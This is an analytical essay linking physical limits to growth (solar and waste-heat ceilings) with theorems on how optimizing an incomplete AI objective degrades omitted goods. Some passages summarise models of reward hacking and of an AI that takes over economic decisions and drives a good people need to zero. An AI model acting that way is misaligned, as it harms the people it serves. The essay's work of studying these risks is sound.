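# Physical limits to growth and the return of fixed-budget tradeoffs

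## Growth, fixed budgets and the goods an objective leaves out

Economic growth is a sustained rise in the inflation-adjusted value of what an economy produces. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for many generations, and a growing economy can devote more to almost everything at once, including factories, hospitals, parks and free time. This matters for the design of artificial intelligence (AI) because people often give an AI system a goal that covers only part of what they care about, and the system may then draw resources away from the rest. If growth has so far protected the goods that nobody measures, what happens to them when growth must stop?

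Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, when resources are limited and certain other conditions hold, a system that keeps optimizing an incomplete goal eventually leaves people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. Their proof assumes that the resource limit is fixed. In a growing economy the limit rises every year, so neglected goods can increase even as their share of the total shrinks. But physics restricts how much energy a civilization can use, how much heat it can shed into space, how much it can compute and how fast it can travel, so growth may not protect those goods indefinitely.

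No published work appears to connect the physical limits to growth with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about AI goals, so every link between them is an inference. The writer Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, and the physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), ask how long growth can last, but neither applies the answer to what an AI system's goal omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not ask whether their resource limit could grow. Numbers marked (arithmetic) are new calculations, and (illustration) marks a made-up example or a new derivation. None of these come from a published source.

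### A town with a budget of 100

Suppose a town puts an AI system in charge of its resources. The residents care about income, health and quiet. Each of these is an *attribute*, a feature of the world that people value. Income is the easiest to measure, so the town instructs the system to maximize it. This instruction is the *proxy objective*, the goal that an optimizer receives, which mentions only some of the attributes people value. Health and quiet are *omitted attributes* because the proxy objective does not mention them.

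The town has a *budget* of 100 units of resources, which includes its labour, energy, land and time. It could have a lot of income and very little quiet, the reverse, or a moderate amount of everything. The *feasible set* is all the combinations that this budget and the available technology allow. While the town wastes some of its resources, the system can raise income without reducing health or quiet. Once the waste is gone, the system can raise income further only by reducing health or quiet, unless the budget grows.

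At the start, 40 units go to health and quiet. The budget then doubles and stays level, while the system keeps moving resources towards income.

| Stage (illustration) | Budget | Share for health and quiet | Units for health and quiet | Units for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| After growth | 200 | 25% | 50 | 150 |
| Later, with no growth | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |

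The resources that go to the omitted attributes equal the budget multiplied by their share of it. In the growth period, the budget doubles and their share falls to five eighths of its starting level, so the resources they receive rise by a quarter. In the later period, the budget is fixed, so those resources fall in proportion to the share. Although the town is twice as rich by the end, health and quiet receive half the resources they did at the start.

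A resident who saw only the growth period and looked only at totals would have seen income and the omitted attributes rise together, with no sign of a conflict. But the omitted attributes' share fell the whole time, which was evidence of one. For the same reason, a long record of growth in which most things improved is not enough by itself to determine whether an incomplete objective is harmless.

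The example counts units of resources, which are only a rough stand-in for how well people fare, and it leaves out some things that could change the answer. If the town's population doubled along with its budget, 50 units would be a loss per person. With better medicine, 20 units could produce more health than 40 once did. Quiet might decline, though, since 180 units of income-earning activity make more noise than 60.

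The things people value but an objective leaves out are often the ones that are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two into the objective. Well-being is extremely hard to measure. The budget in this example is users' finite attention and the finite space on the screen. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* extends the pattern to whole societies, contrasting, for example, reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime. He expects machine learning to widen the gap between what is optimized and what people value, because trial and error on a huge scale works best on goals that can be measured quickly. He also expects prosperity to make the problem harder to see: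 "People really will be getting richer for a while."

Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output, is the obvious candidate for a whole economy's proxy objective. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that developing highly capable AI inside an economy whose goal is endless growth would amount to training the AI to pursue growth. The mechanism they describe works through the incentives of competition, profit and speed. Nobody would have to program a machine to "maximize GDP", which makes the mechanism harder to verify than it would be in a single system with a written objective.

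An objective can respond to every attribute and still be a simplified version of what people want. Neth (2026) made this criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes it up. As an illustration, a system that maximized the plain sum of income, health and quiet might sell nearly all the quiet for income, a bargain the residents would refuse. The paper finds a condition under which objectives that depend on every attribute can also be catastrophic, so adding the missing items to an objective would not necessarily solve the problem. The pull on resources is still easiest to see when an objective omits health or quiet, because the optimizer then gains nothing by leaving a unit of resources with either.

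### How long growth takes to reach a given size

A budget that grows at a yearly rate *g* is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting size after *t* years. Setting this equal to a target multiple *M* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln *M* / ln(1 + *g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The International Monetary Fund, in its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026*, projects world growth of 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, so 3% is a fair figure for the present pace. A rate of 30% can stand for the "explosive" growth that some researchers expect if AI comes to replace human labour and speed up invention. O'Neill and colleagues, who survey such forecasts, also report low estimates in which AI adds only a few percent to GDP over a decade.

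| Growth in the budget (arithmetic) | Years at 3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 23 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 78 | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 234 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 times | 467 | 53 |

Karnofsky assumes growth of 2% a year, which he considers a decent guess for the most developed economies. He finds that the economy would double about every 35 years and reach roughly 3×10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The formula gives the same numbers. He estimates that the galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so by then there would have to be several economies the size of today's for every atom.

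The table shows that the time an economy takes to reach a physical limit depends much more on its growth rate than on the size of the limit. At a given rate, a millionfold increase takes only twice as long as a thousandfold one. If an estimate of a limit is too low by a factor of ten, a 3% economy reaches the actual limit 78 years later than predicted, and a 30% economy about nine years later (arithmetic). Rough estimates of physical limits are therefore good enough for many purposes. By comparison, raising the growth rate from 3% to 30% cuts the waiting time by a factor of almost nine (arithmetic).

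Steady growth also gives little warning of a limit. O'Neill and colleagues cite the physicist Albert Bartlett, who considered people's failure to understand the exponential function their greatest shortcoming. They point out that each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Half of the possible budget is therefore still unused one doubling before the limit. At 3% annual growth, that point comes about 23 years before the limit, and at 30% it comes less than three years before (arithmetic).

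The formula needs the growth rate of whatever the limit restricts, which is easy to get wrong. By Murphy's account, world output has grown at about 3% a year because energy use grew at about 2% while the energy needed per dollar of output fell by about 1%. For a limit on energy, the relevant rate is 2%, at which a thousandfold increase takes about 349 years (arithmetic). The formula also assumes a steady rate, and there is little historical reason to expect one. Karnofsky emphasizes that growth has accelerated over the long run and could now stagnate, explode or collapse. Murphy sees signs that growth in energy use has weakened over the last fifty years. The results are best read as estimates of when growth would have to stop if its rate stayed the same.

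### Ceilings, growth-rate limits and running out of a material

People use the phrase "limits to growth" for at least three different things, and they have different consequences for omitted attributes.

A *ceiling* is a physical maximum on the size of a budget. Sunlight is the standard example. Nature sets the rate at which it arrives, as Murphy notes, and no investment on the ground can make that rate arbitrarily large. A civilization at a ceiling can keep using the same flow of energy for a very long time, but it cannot use more. Its budget is then *fixed*, as in the last row of the town's table, so if the share going to health and quiet falls further, the amount going to them falls by the same proportion.

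A *growth-rate limit* is a physical maximum on how fast an economy can expand, whatever size it eventually reaches. The speed of light imposes one. Murphy observes that even light needs at least 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a civilization could not gather the energy of the galaxy's stars as fast as exponential growth would require, however many stars there are. Under such a limit, the budget may keep growing, but too slowly to maintain its earlier percentage growth rate. Attributes omitted from the objective can then still avoid declining, provided that their share of the budget falls more slowly than the budget grows.

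*Material exhaustion* means using up the finite stock of one substance, such as oil or copper. Much of the public argument has been about this, largely because of *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used a computer model to track population, farm and industrial output, non-renewable resources and pollution. In Murphy's summary, most sets of assumptions led to collapse before 2100, and growth still reversed when the model combined doubled resource estimates, heavy recycling, better technology and strict pollution control. Economists attacked the report at length, and many people now believe that events refuted it, though Murphy thinks it is too early to say so.

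Exhaustion differs from the two physical maxima because substitutes can relieve it. A society that runs short of copper can use another metal, and one that runs short of oil can turn to sunlight or nuclear power. Murphy doubts that substitutes will always be found, and he points out that fifty years of searching have produced no new source of energy. He also thinks a peak and decline in energy use is more realistic than a long plateau. If he is right, a shortage may end growth well before any ceiling does, and a shrinking budget would harm omitted attributes more than a level one. But that depends on geology and invention, which differ for each material. A limit on heat applies to every energy technology, including those not yet invented, so ceilings and growth-rate limits are a more reliable basis for judging whether growth can protect omitted attributes forever.

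Some people hope that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task that a human can, will come close to ending scarcity. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) rejects that idea and lists energy, computing power, minerals, land, time and attention among the things that would remain scarce. On this account, intelligence might stop being the main bottleneck, but the budget would still be limited. An AGI could move an economy towards its physical ceiling much faster, and might find new uses for resources, without raising the ceiling.

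### What the argument has to assume

The conclusion that omitted attributes will decline once growth ends depends on four claims: growth relaxes the tradeoff between the proxy objective and everything else, growth ends, the optimizer keeps working afterwards, and nothing else protects the omitted goods. In the town illustration, health and quiet would keep their 50 units indefinitely if the system stopped shifting resources when growth stopped, or if a law reserved those units for them, however hard the system pursued income.

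Murphy and Karnofsky both lend some support to the first claim. Murphy remarks that growth lets a society avoid quarrels over how to divide the pie by making the pie bigger, and Karnofsky describes a stagnant future in which everyone is concerned with dividing up what there is. O'Neill and colleagues are less optimistic about growth. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which holds that rising output remains closely tied to energy and material use and that extra income adds little to well-being once people's needs are met. They cite research that finds humanity already beyond seven of the nine "planetary boundaries", the environmental thresholds that some scientists use to define a safe range for civilization. If they are right, some omitted attributes are already declining while the budget still grows. That would undercut the first claim, but it would not reassure people who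 care about those attributes.

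## What the theorem on omitted attributes proves, and where it needs a fixed limit

Anyone who expects omitted attributes to decline once growth ends is relying on a *degradation result*, a theorem that optimizing a proxy objective eventually drives omitted attributes, or people's true utility, to a low level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved two such theorems, Theorem 1 about omitted attributes and Theorem 2 about utility. They need separate treatment because a growing budget can make up for lost utility without restoring any of the attributes that disappeared.

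### The model and Theorem 1

In the model, a state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute people value. The function *U*(*s*) gives people's true utility, and *C*(*s*) compares the resources the state uses with those available. Both functions are continuous and rise whenever any attribute rises. A state is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and no attribute is below its own lower bound, *b*.

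People cannot change the world themselves in this model. They give an AI system a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The system then moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states, which the paper calls incremental optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume complete optimization, meaning that over time the proxy objective approaches the highest value that any feasible state could give it, or rises without limit if there is no highest value. They assume nothing else about how the system works, so the theorems cover every algorithm that optimizes in this sense.

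Theorem 1 states that if the path settles to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose that the proxy objective includes income but not quiet, and that quiet is still above its minimum in the final state. Reducing quiet slightly would leave the proxy objective unchanged and free resources for at least a small increase in income, which would raise the proxy objective. The supposed final state was therefore not the best one available, which contradicts the assumption that optimization is complete.

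Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this proof requires only that the proxy objective rise with the attributes it mentions. The proof does not use true utility, so Theorem 1 does not establish whether people end up worse off. They might care so little about quiet that they would be better off losing all of it for more income.

### Theorem 2 and its two conditions

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the bargain must turn bad. Pick any level of utility *u*, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization *u-costly* if complete optimization is certain to bring true utility down to *u* or below. (If the proxy objective only touches its maximum now and then, utility need only be that low now and then.) The theorem says that two statements are equivalent:

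1. For every *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact.
2. For every *u*, every incomplete proxy objective and every attribute it omits, optimization is *u*-costly if that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

A set of states is *compact* if it includes its own boundary and does not stretch infinitely far in any direction. The first statement therefore means, roughly, that if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result either exceeds the budget or is bad. This condition ignores the lower bounds, so it must hold even for states where some attributes are hugely negative.

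Compactness leads to a loss because it guarantees that the proxy objective has a maximum over the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least *u*. If an omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough, a system at that maximum can take a little from the omitted attribute and add a little to a mentioned one, which raises the proxy objective above its value anywhere in the set. A system that fully maximizes the proxy objective must therefore leave the set, and utility falls below *u*. Conversely, if compactness fails for some *u*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy objective and a path along which optimization is complete but utility keeps returning to at least *u*.

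The theorem's requirement of a low enough lower bound is easy to overlook. In Neth's example, people care about happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. People who began with 3 units of each lose, since their utility was 6, while people who began with 2 of each gain slightly, since theirs was 4. Compactness holds in both cases, but the second group gains because beauty cannot fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, utility would end at about −5.7 (own calculation), and both groups would lose.

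Neth also objects that compactness rules out too much. If utility never falls below some worst level, setting *u* at that level puts every feasible state in the set. The set then stretches to infinity and is not compact, even though optimizing the wrong thing can still do serious harm. Theorem 2 therefore guarantees unlimited loss when its conditions hold, but limited losses can occur when they don't.

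Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together are sufficient for compactness. The main one concerns an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained from slightly more of the attribute divided by the increase in cost. Sensitivity must never rise as the attribute increases, and it must tend to zero. It can fall because people value each additional unit less, or because each additional unit takes more resources to produce. The other two conditions are that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute, and that the cost of an additional unit always stays above some fixed positive amount.

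### The recommender example, with a small budget and a large one

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender, true utility is the plain sum of the four attributes, and the resource limit is

revenue² + engagement² + diversity² + well-being² ≤ 100.

Since the attributes are squared, each additional unit of an attribute adds more to the cost than the previous one. Squares also rise as a number falls below zero, which would break the model's rule that cost rises with every attribute. The calculations below therefore set all four lower bounds to zero. With those bounds, the example can show a loss, but not the unlimited loss of Theorem 2.

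For illustration, suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each. This uses 80 of the 100 units and gives a utility of 16. The system maximizes revenue plus engagement, and raises the two equally. It first spends the 20 spare units, which lifts revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each and utility to 19.5 without reducing anything else. After that, it has to take resources from diversity and well-being. Utility still rises for a while, reaches 20 when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being go to zero. Utility also rises, levels off and then falls in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own plot.

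Now raise the limit to 10,000.

| Recommender example (arithmetic) | Limit of 100 | Limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each attribute under an even split | 5 | 50 |
| Utility under an even split | 20 | 200 |
| Revenue and engagement after full optimization | 7.1 each | 70.7 each |
| Diversity and well-being after full optimization | 0 | 0 |
| Utility after full optimization | 14.1 | 141 |

People who started with the even split under the smaller limit had a utility of 20. After growth and full optimization, they have a utility of 141 but no diversity or well-being. Theorem 1 holds under both limits, but under the larger one people no longer lose utility overall. Doubling the limit to 200, rather than expanding it a hundredfold, is enough to prevent that loss, because full optimization then gives a utility of 20 (arithmetic). If a plain sum really describes people's values, one doubling of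 the budget offsets the complete loss of two of the four things they value.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the baseline. Neth distinguishes utility lost relative to the best feasible state from utility lost relative to the starting state. In the recommender example, as the limit rises, the shortfall from the best state grows from 5.9 to 59, while the loss relative to the initial even split becomes a gain of 121 (arithmetic).

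Neth proposes replacing compactness with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. If it holds, Theorem 1 implies that complete optimization makes people worse off than they are now. In the recommender example, starting from the even split, the condition holds at a limit of 100. It fails once the limit passes about 133, because revenue, engagement and diversity together can then outweigh a total loss of well-being (arithmetic). Growth can therefore make the condition fail where it once held.

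The result is very different if every attribute is essential. As an illustration, suppose utility is four times the geometric mean of the attributes (the fourth root of their product). An even split still gives 20 under the small limit and 200 under the large one, but if any attribute is zero, utility is zero whatever the budget. This function does not quite fit the assumptions of Theorem 2, because when one attribute is zero, more of another adds nothing. Theorem 1 still applies, since its proof does not use true utility. A system that maximized revenue plus engagement would therefore bring utility to zero with a limit of 100, 10,000 or 10 billion.

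*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) applies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result to an essential good in a growing economy. An AI that has taken over economic decisions maximizes one kind of consumption over all future time. The objective omits a second kind that people also need, such as fresh water, specific nutrients, oxygen or a survivable air temperature. Output that nobody consumes becomes new capital and raises later output, so the budget can keep growing. But each unit of the second good still uses resources and adds nothing to the objective, so the AI sets that good to its minimum, typically zero, and people die.

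Growth does not help at all in this model, because the AI optimizes for its objective from the start. The only delay Growiec and Prettner consider is that the AI may at first be unable to produce the good it wants without also producing the one people need, in which case people survive until it invents a way. They also assume that energy will be plentiful enough not to hold back growth. Their result therefore does not depend on a ceiling on growth, and it leaves open what such a ceiling would add.

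### A limit that moves

As an illustration, we can allow for growth by replacing the fixed limit *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 with *C*(*s*) ≤ *R*(*t*), where *R*(*t*) is the amount of extra resources available at time *t*.

Suppose *R*(*t*) grows without bound. Every state then eventually becomes feasible, no matter how many resources it requires. The relevant set for Theorem 2 now contains every state with utility of at least *u*. This set is unbounded, because adding more of everything never takes utility below *u*. It is therefore not compact, and the theorem no longer guarantees a loss. A system could hold diversity and well-being constant and devote all the growth to revenue and engagement. Both would rise forever, so optimization would be complete in the sense the theorem requires, and nobody would lose anything. Theorem 1 does not apply either, because the path never converges.

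Even with unlimited growth, the budget is finite at each moment, so a system that maximized the proxy objective at every moment, and not just eventually, would keep the omitted attributes at their minimum. This happens in Growiec and Prettner's model. The outcome for the omitted attributes therefore depends on how thoroughly the system optimizes along the way, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's definition of complete optimization does not specify.

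The theorem's result also depends on whether the system ignores the omitted attributes entirely. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study an AI agent that divides a limited amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which its evaluators measure. They note that the budget may grow but is finite at any given moment. The agent has partly absorbed people's real goals, so it gives each unmeasured dimension (1 − λ) times its true weight, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than they would under the best allocation, and usually get less. They still get some, provided that the first bit of effort on any dimension is extremely productive.

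As an illustration, suppose one measured and one unmeasured dimension matter equally, quality is the square root of effort, and the evaluation gives the measured dimension its true weight. The best allocation splits effort equally. With λ at 0.5, the unmeasured dimension gets 20% of the effort, and with λ at 0.9 it gets about 1%. If the budget doubles, that share stays the same, so the amount of effort doubles. In this model, growth therefore raises even the neglected dimensions, and when growth stops they stay where they are.

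Wang and Huang prove their results for a single period and leave a dynamic version to future work. They also conjecture, with only a partial argument, that a larger budget could eventually reduce welfare. In their model, an agent with more resources is also more capable, and it might find it worthwhile to use some of those resources to make its work harder to evaluate. If the conjecture is correct, growth could harm people well before it reached any limit.

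### A limit that levels off

If *R*(*t*) rises and then levels off at a ceiling, the system again faces a fixed limit, and both theorems apply to that limit when their other conditions hold. The earlier growth doesn't matter, because the theorems are about where the path ends. The system must keep optimizing the same incomplete objective after growth stops. For Theorem 2, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must also be compact under the final limit, and the lower bound of an omitted attribute must be low enough.

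How far omitted attributes must be able to fall for growth to leave people worse off depends on the size of the final budget. In Neth's example with beauty able to fall to −10, utility ended at about −5.7. If the budget limit were 2,000 instead of 20, utility would end at about 1 (my calculation). This is much better than −5.7, but still below the 6 that the better-off group started with. A civilization that reached a very high ceiling could therefore lose every omitted attribute and still be better off by its own standards than before growth began, unless some of those attributes were essential.

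A ceiling is not enough by itself to cause a loss, however. Neth gives an example in which utility and cost are both linear. True utility is *x* + 2*y*, the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the proxy objective is *y* alone. Each time the system moves a unit of resources from *x* to *y*, people lose 1 unit of utility and gain 2. If neither attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with *x* at zero and *y* at 5, which is the best feasible state. Lowering the bound on *x* raises utility further. With a bound of −100, *y* reaches 105 and utility reaches 110 (arithmetic). The limit is as hard as any physical one, and the omitted attribute still falls as far as it can, but compactness does not lead to a loss here because trading *x* for *y* always benefits people.

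Choosing the wrong attribute would still lead to a worse outcome in the same linear world. A system that maximized *x* would end with a utility of 5 if the bounds were zero, and −95 if *y* could fall to −100 (arithmetic). The linear example shows only that not every incomplete objective leads to a loss.

### Later results on imperfect objectives

Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, Cross and colleagues' result on objectives that include every attribute requires a bounded feasible set. It depends on the states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If any of these states has a utility of *η* or less, then fully optimizing some objective that rises with every attribute will bring utility down to *η* or less. If none does, no such objective exists. In the recommender example, the worst of these states puts everything into one attribute, for a utility of 10. With a limit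 of 10,000, the worst state has a utility of 100 (arithmetic). Growth therefore improves the worst case here too, as long as a plain sum describes what people value. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that bad objectives exist, and that estimating how likely training is to produce one would take further assumptions.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a formal argument for catastrophe that does not depend on scarcity. They consider a system that optimizes a fixed objective which scores outcomes rather than actions. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what a system acting in complete ignorance would achieve. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system produces a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they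 want. Random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The danger comes from the system's skill at finding extreme outcomes. The model has no resource budget that could grow, so if their conditions hold, neither faster growth nor a higher ceiling would remove the danger.

### No dates and no speeds

Neither of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems gives a timescale. Time in their model mostly just orders the states, and complete optimization is a condition on the path's limit. A system could meet that condition whether it stripped a town of its quiet in an afternoon or over ten million years. Neth makes the same point with Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, and adds that any conclusion about speed requires further assumptions about the path.

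Physics may let us estimate roughly when a budget must level off, but the theorems do not establish whether omitted attributes will fall before then, soon after or long after. The timing depends on how quickly the system shifts resources compared with how quickly the budget grows, so predicting it requires a separate assumption, such as a yearly rate at which the omitted attributes' share shrinks. The theorems also assume that the proxy objective stays the same throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under certain conditions, people can avoid the loss by continuing to revise the objective.

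## Energy and heat: how far growth can go on Earth and around the Sun

Energy is a good starting point for estimating when a budget must level off, because every activity uses energy and two of its limits are fairly easy to calculate. These are the amount of sunlight that reaches Earth and the amount of heat Earth can radiate into space at a tolerable temperature.

### Murphy's extrapolation

In the 2011 Do the Math blog post *Galactic-Scale Energy*, Murphy first calculated how long energy use could keep growing. US energy use had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650, but he used 2.3% for convenience, because that rate multiplies energy use by ten each century. He started from world energy use of 12 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts). If solar panels covered all the land on Earth and captured 20% of the sunlight that the planet does not reflect, they would supply about 7,000 TW, or 600 times world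 use. At 2.3% growth, demand would reach that level in about 275 years. Murphy then dropped the practical constraints. Panels with 100% efficiency, which he admitted were a fantasy, would add 70 years, and covering the oceans would add another 55. After 400 years, demand would equal all the solar power available at the surface.

In his 2022 article, Murphy starts from 18 TW and counts all the sunlight that strikes the planet, about 173,000 TW (arithmetic), including the part Earth reflects. Energy use still passes that limit in about 400 years, and it passes the Sun's whole output in about 1,300 years. Either change alone would have moved the first date by less than 20 years (arithmetic), and the two nearly cancel each other out.

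Murphy does not expect any of this to happen. In 2011 he called his assumptions "deeply flawed", and in 2022 he used the sequence to illustrate how absurd it is to project past growth rates far into the future. Those rates depended on a rising population and on fossil fuels, and he expects growth in fossil fuel use to end within decades.

According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, or an average of about 19 TW (arithmetic). Demand had grown sixfold in 75 years, or about 2.4% a year (arithmetic), so Murphy's rate fits that period well, but it is too high for recent years. The Energy Institute reports growth of 1.7% for 2025. The International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) gives 1.3% for 2025, after an average of 1.4% a year over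 the previous decade. At 1.4% a year, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 660 years and the Sun's total output in about 2,200 (arithmetic).

### From sunlight to boiling point

A civilization with nuclear fusion could use more energy than sunlight supplies, but it would still have to get rid of the heat.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as *waste heat*, a term that covers useful energy as well as losses. The think tank Ember estimates that the world wastes two thirds of its energy supply as heat. The useful third turns into heat too, such as when a train's motion warms its brakes and the surrounding air, or when a room's walls absorb the light from a lamp. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, trace this to the second law of thermodynamics and note that engineers can reduce waste heat but never eliminate it.

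The limit follows from comparing the energy that enters and leaves the planet.

1. Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to each square metre of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun. A sphere has four times the area of its disc, so the average over the whole surface is 340 watts per square metre (W/m²).
2. Earth reflects about 29% of this and absorbs the other 240 W/m².
3. Earth can lose that energy only by radiating it into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, an ideal surface at temperature *T* radiates σ*T*⁴ per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and *T* is in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero).
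4. At a steady temperature, outflow equals inflow. Setting σ*T*⁴ equal to 240 gives 255 K, or −18 °C.
5. Greenhouse gases keep the surface warmer than this. Murphy simply adds 33 K for them, which gives 288 K, or 15 °C, close to Earth's actual average.

Human heat adds to the inflow, so Murphy's equation for the surface temperature is

*T* = ( [*F*(1 − α) + *p*₀ e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀))] / 4σ )^(1/4) + 33,

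where *F* is the 1,360 watts of sunlight, α is the share that Earth reflects, *p*₀ is human heat in the starting year *t*₀, and *r* is its growth rate. He divides human heat by the area of Earth's disc, which is why 4σ appears in the equation instead of σ.

Water boils at 373 K. Subtracting the 33 K of greenhouse warming leaves 340 K, at which an ideal surface radiates about 758 W/m². Sunlight supplies 240 W/m² of that, so human activity would have to supply the other 518 W/m² or so. Across the planet, that is about 264,000 TW, or 14,000 times present energy use. If energy use grew tenfold each century, it would reach that level in about 414 years (arithmetic). Murphy's answer is just over 400 years.

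The power needed to boil the oceans is about one and a half times all the sunlight that strikes Earth (arithmetic), so ground-based solar power alone could never do it. A source such as fusion could, and its fuel would probably not run out first. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that if energy demand grew 3% a year, the deuterium in seawater, a fusion fuel, would last about 680 years, while waste heat would bring Earth's surface to boiling point in about 330. Nachtrieb and Smith call this boiling threshold the Kelvin limit and put the time to reach it at roughly 10 divided by the growth rate, or 1,000 years at 1%. Their equations start from 254 K, the temperature Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from the actual 288 K would shorten the time by about 7% (arithmetic).

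### Budyko's early version

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko made the same argument in the 1960s. In *The effect of solar radiation variations on the climate of the Earth* (Budyko, 1969), he wrote that if energy use kept growing at its then-current rate, in less than two hundred years the heat humans produce would be comparable to the energy arriving from the Sun. He credited the calculation to his 1961 paper. He raised it because his climate model suggested that a small drop in sunlight could cause ice to spread over the whole planet, and he thought human heat would soon rule this out and make melting polar ice the more likely danger.

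To rise within 200 years from around 5 TW to as much power as Earth absorbs from sunlight, energy use would have had to grow by about 5% a year (arithmetic). At that rate, it would have grown almost 40-fold in 75 years, but the Energy Institute reports only sixfold growth. The physics in Budyko's argument is still sound, but energy use has already fallen far behind his projection and could easily fall behind Murphy's too.

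### Trouble long before boiling

People, crops and ecosystems would be in serious difficulty well before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam therefore look for lower thresholds. Their main model treats the planet as having a single average temperature, in balance with the energy it receives. It assumes that all the energy people use becomes heat, that Earth's reflectivity stays constant and that energy use grows at a steady rate. For sources such as fossil fuels and nuclear power, the warming Δ*T* is

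Δ*T* = 288 × [ (1 + *h*/238)^(1/4) − 1 ],

where *h* is human heat in W/m² and 238 is their figure for absorbed sunlight.

They focus on two levels of warming. According to ecological modelling they cite, rapid warming of about 6 K could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At about 42 K of warming, the average temperature reaches 330 K and Earth may enter a "moist greenhouse" state in which it loses much of its water. They also discuss an earlier proposal that 12 K of warming would make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals because of heat stress.

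The table gives the energy use that would cause each level of warming, and the time energy use would take to grow to that amount from 19 TW. All the rows use Balbi and Lingam's formula except the last, which uses Murphy's equation.

| Threshold (arithmetic) | Warming | Human heat, W/m² | Energy use, TW | Years at 2.3% | Years at 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One watt per square metre | 0.3 K | 1 | 510 | 140 | 240 |
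| Biodiversity collapse | 6 K | 20 | 10,000 | 270 | 450 |
| Severe heat stress | 12 K | 42 | 22,000 | 310 | 510 |
| Moist greenhouse | 42 K | 172 | 88,000 | 370 | 610 |
| Boiling | 85 K | 517 | 264,000 | 410 | 690 |

Biodiversity would collapse at about 550 times present energy use, compared with 14,000 times for boiling (arithmetic). The collapse would come about 140 years before boiling at the faster growth rate and about 240 years before at the slower one.

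Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year. The 1,000 years are counted from the start of exponential growth, which they place at about 1800 for humanity, not from today. Starting from present energy use, 1% annual growth would cause 6 K of warming in about 630 years and 42 K in about 850 (arithmetic).

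They support the 1,000-year figure with a second model, which seems to contain an error. In this model, a planet starts at the cold outer edge of its star's habitable zone (the range of distances at which a planet can have liquid water on its surface) and warms until it passes the hot inner edge. They report that a civilization could reach at most 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by power use. That is roughly 300 to 1,000 TW, or 0.6 to 2 W/m² on an Earth-sized planet. By their own formula, this would warm Earth by at most 0.6 K (arithmetic), far too little to cross the habitable zone. A mistake in units may be the cause. For the Sun, the two edges differ by roughly 900 W/m² of sunlight, and putting that number into their equation gives about 1,350 years at 1% growth (arithmetic). The first model is more reliable, and it gives 970 years from 1800 for 6 K of warming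 and 1,180 years for 42 K (arithmetic). "About 1,000 years" is therefore a fair summary but not a strict maximum.

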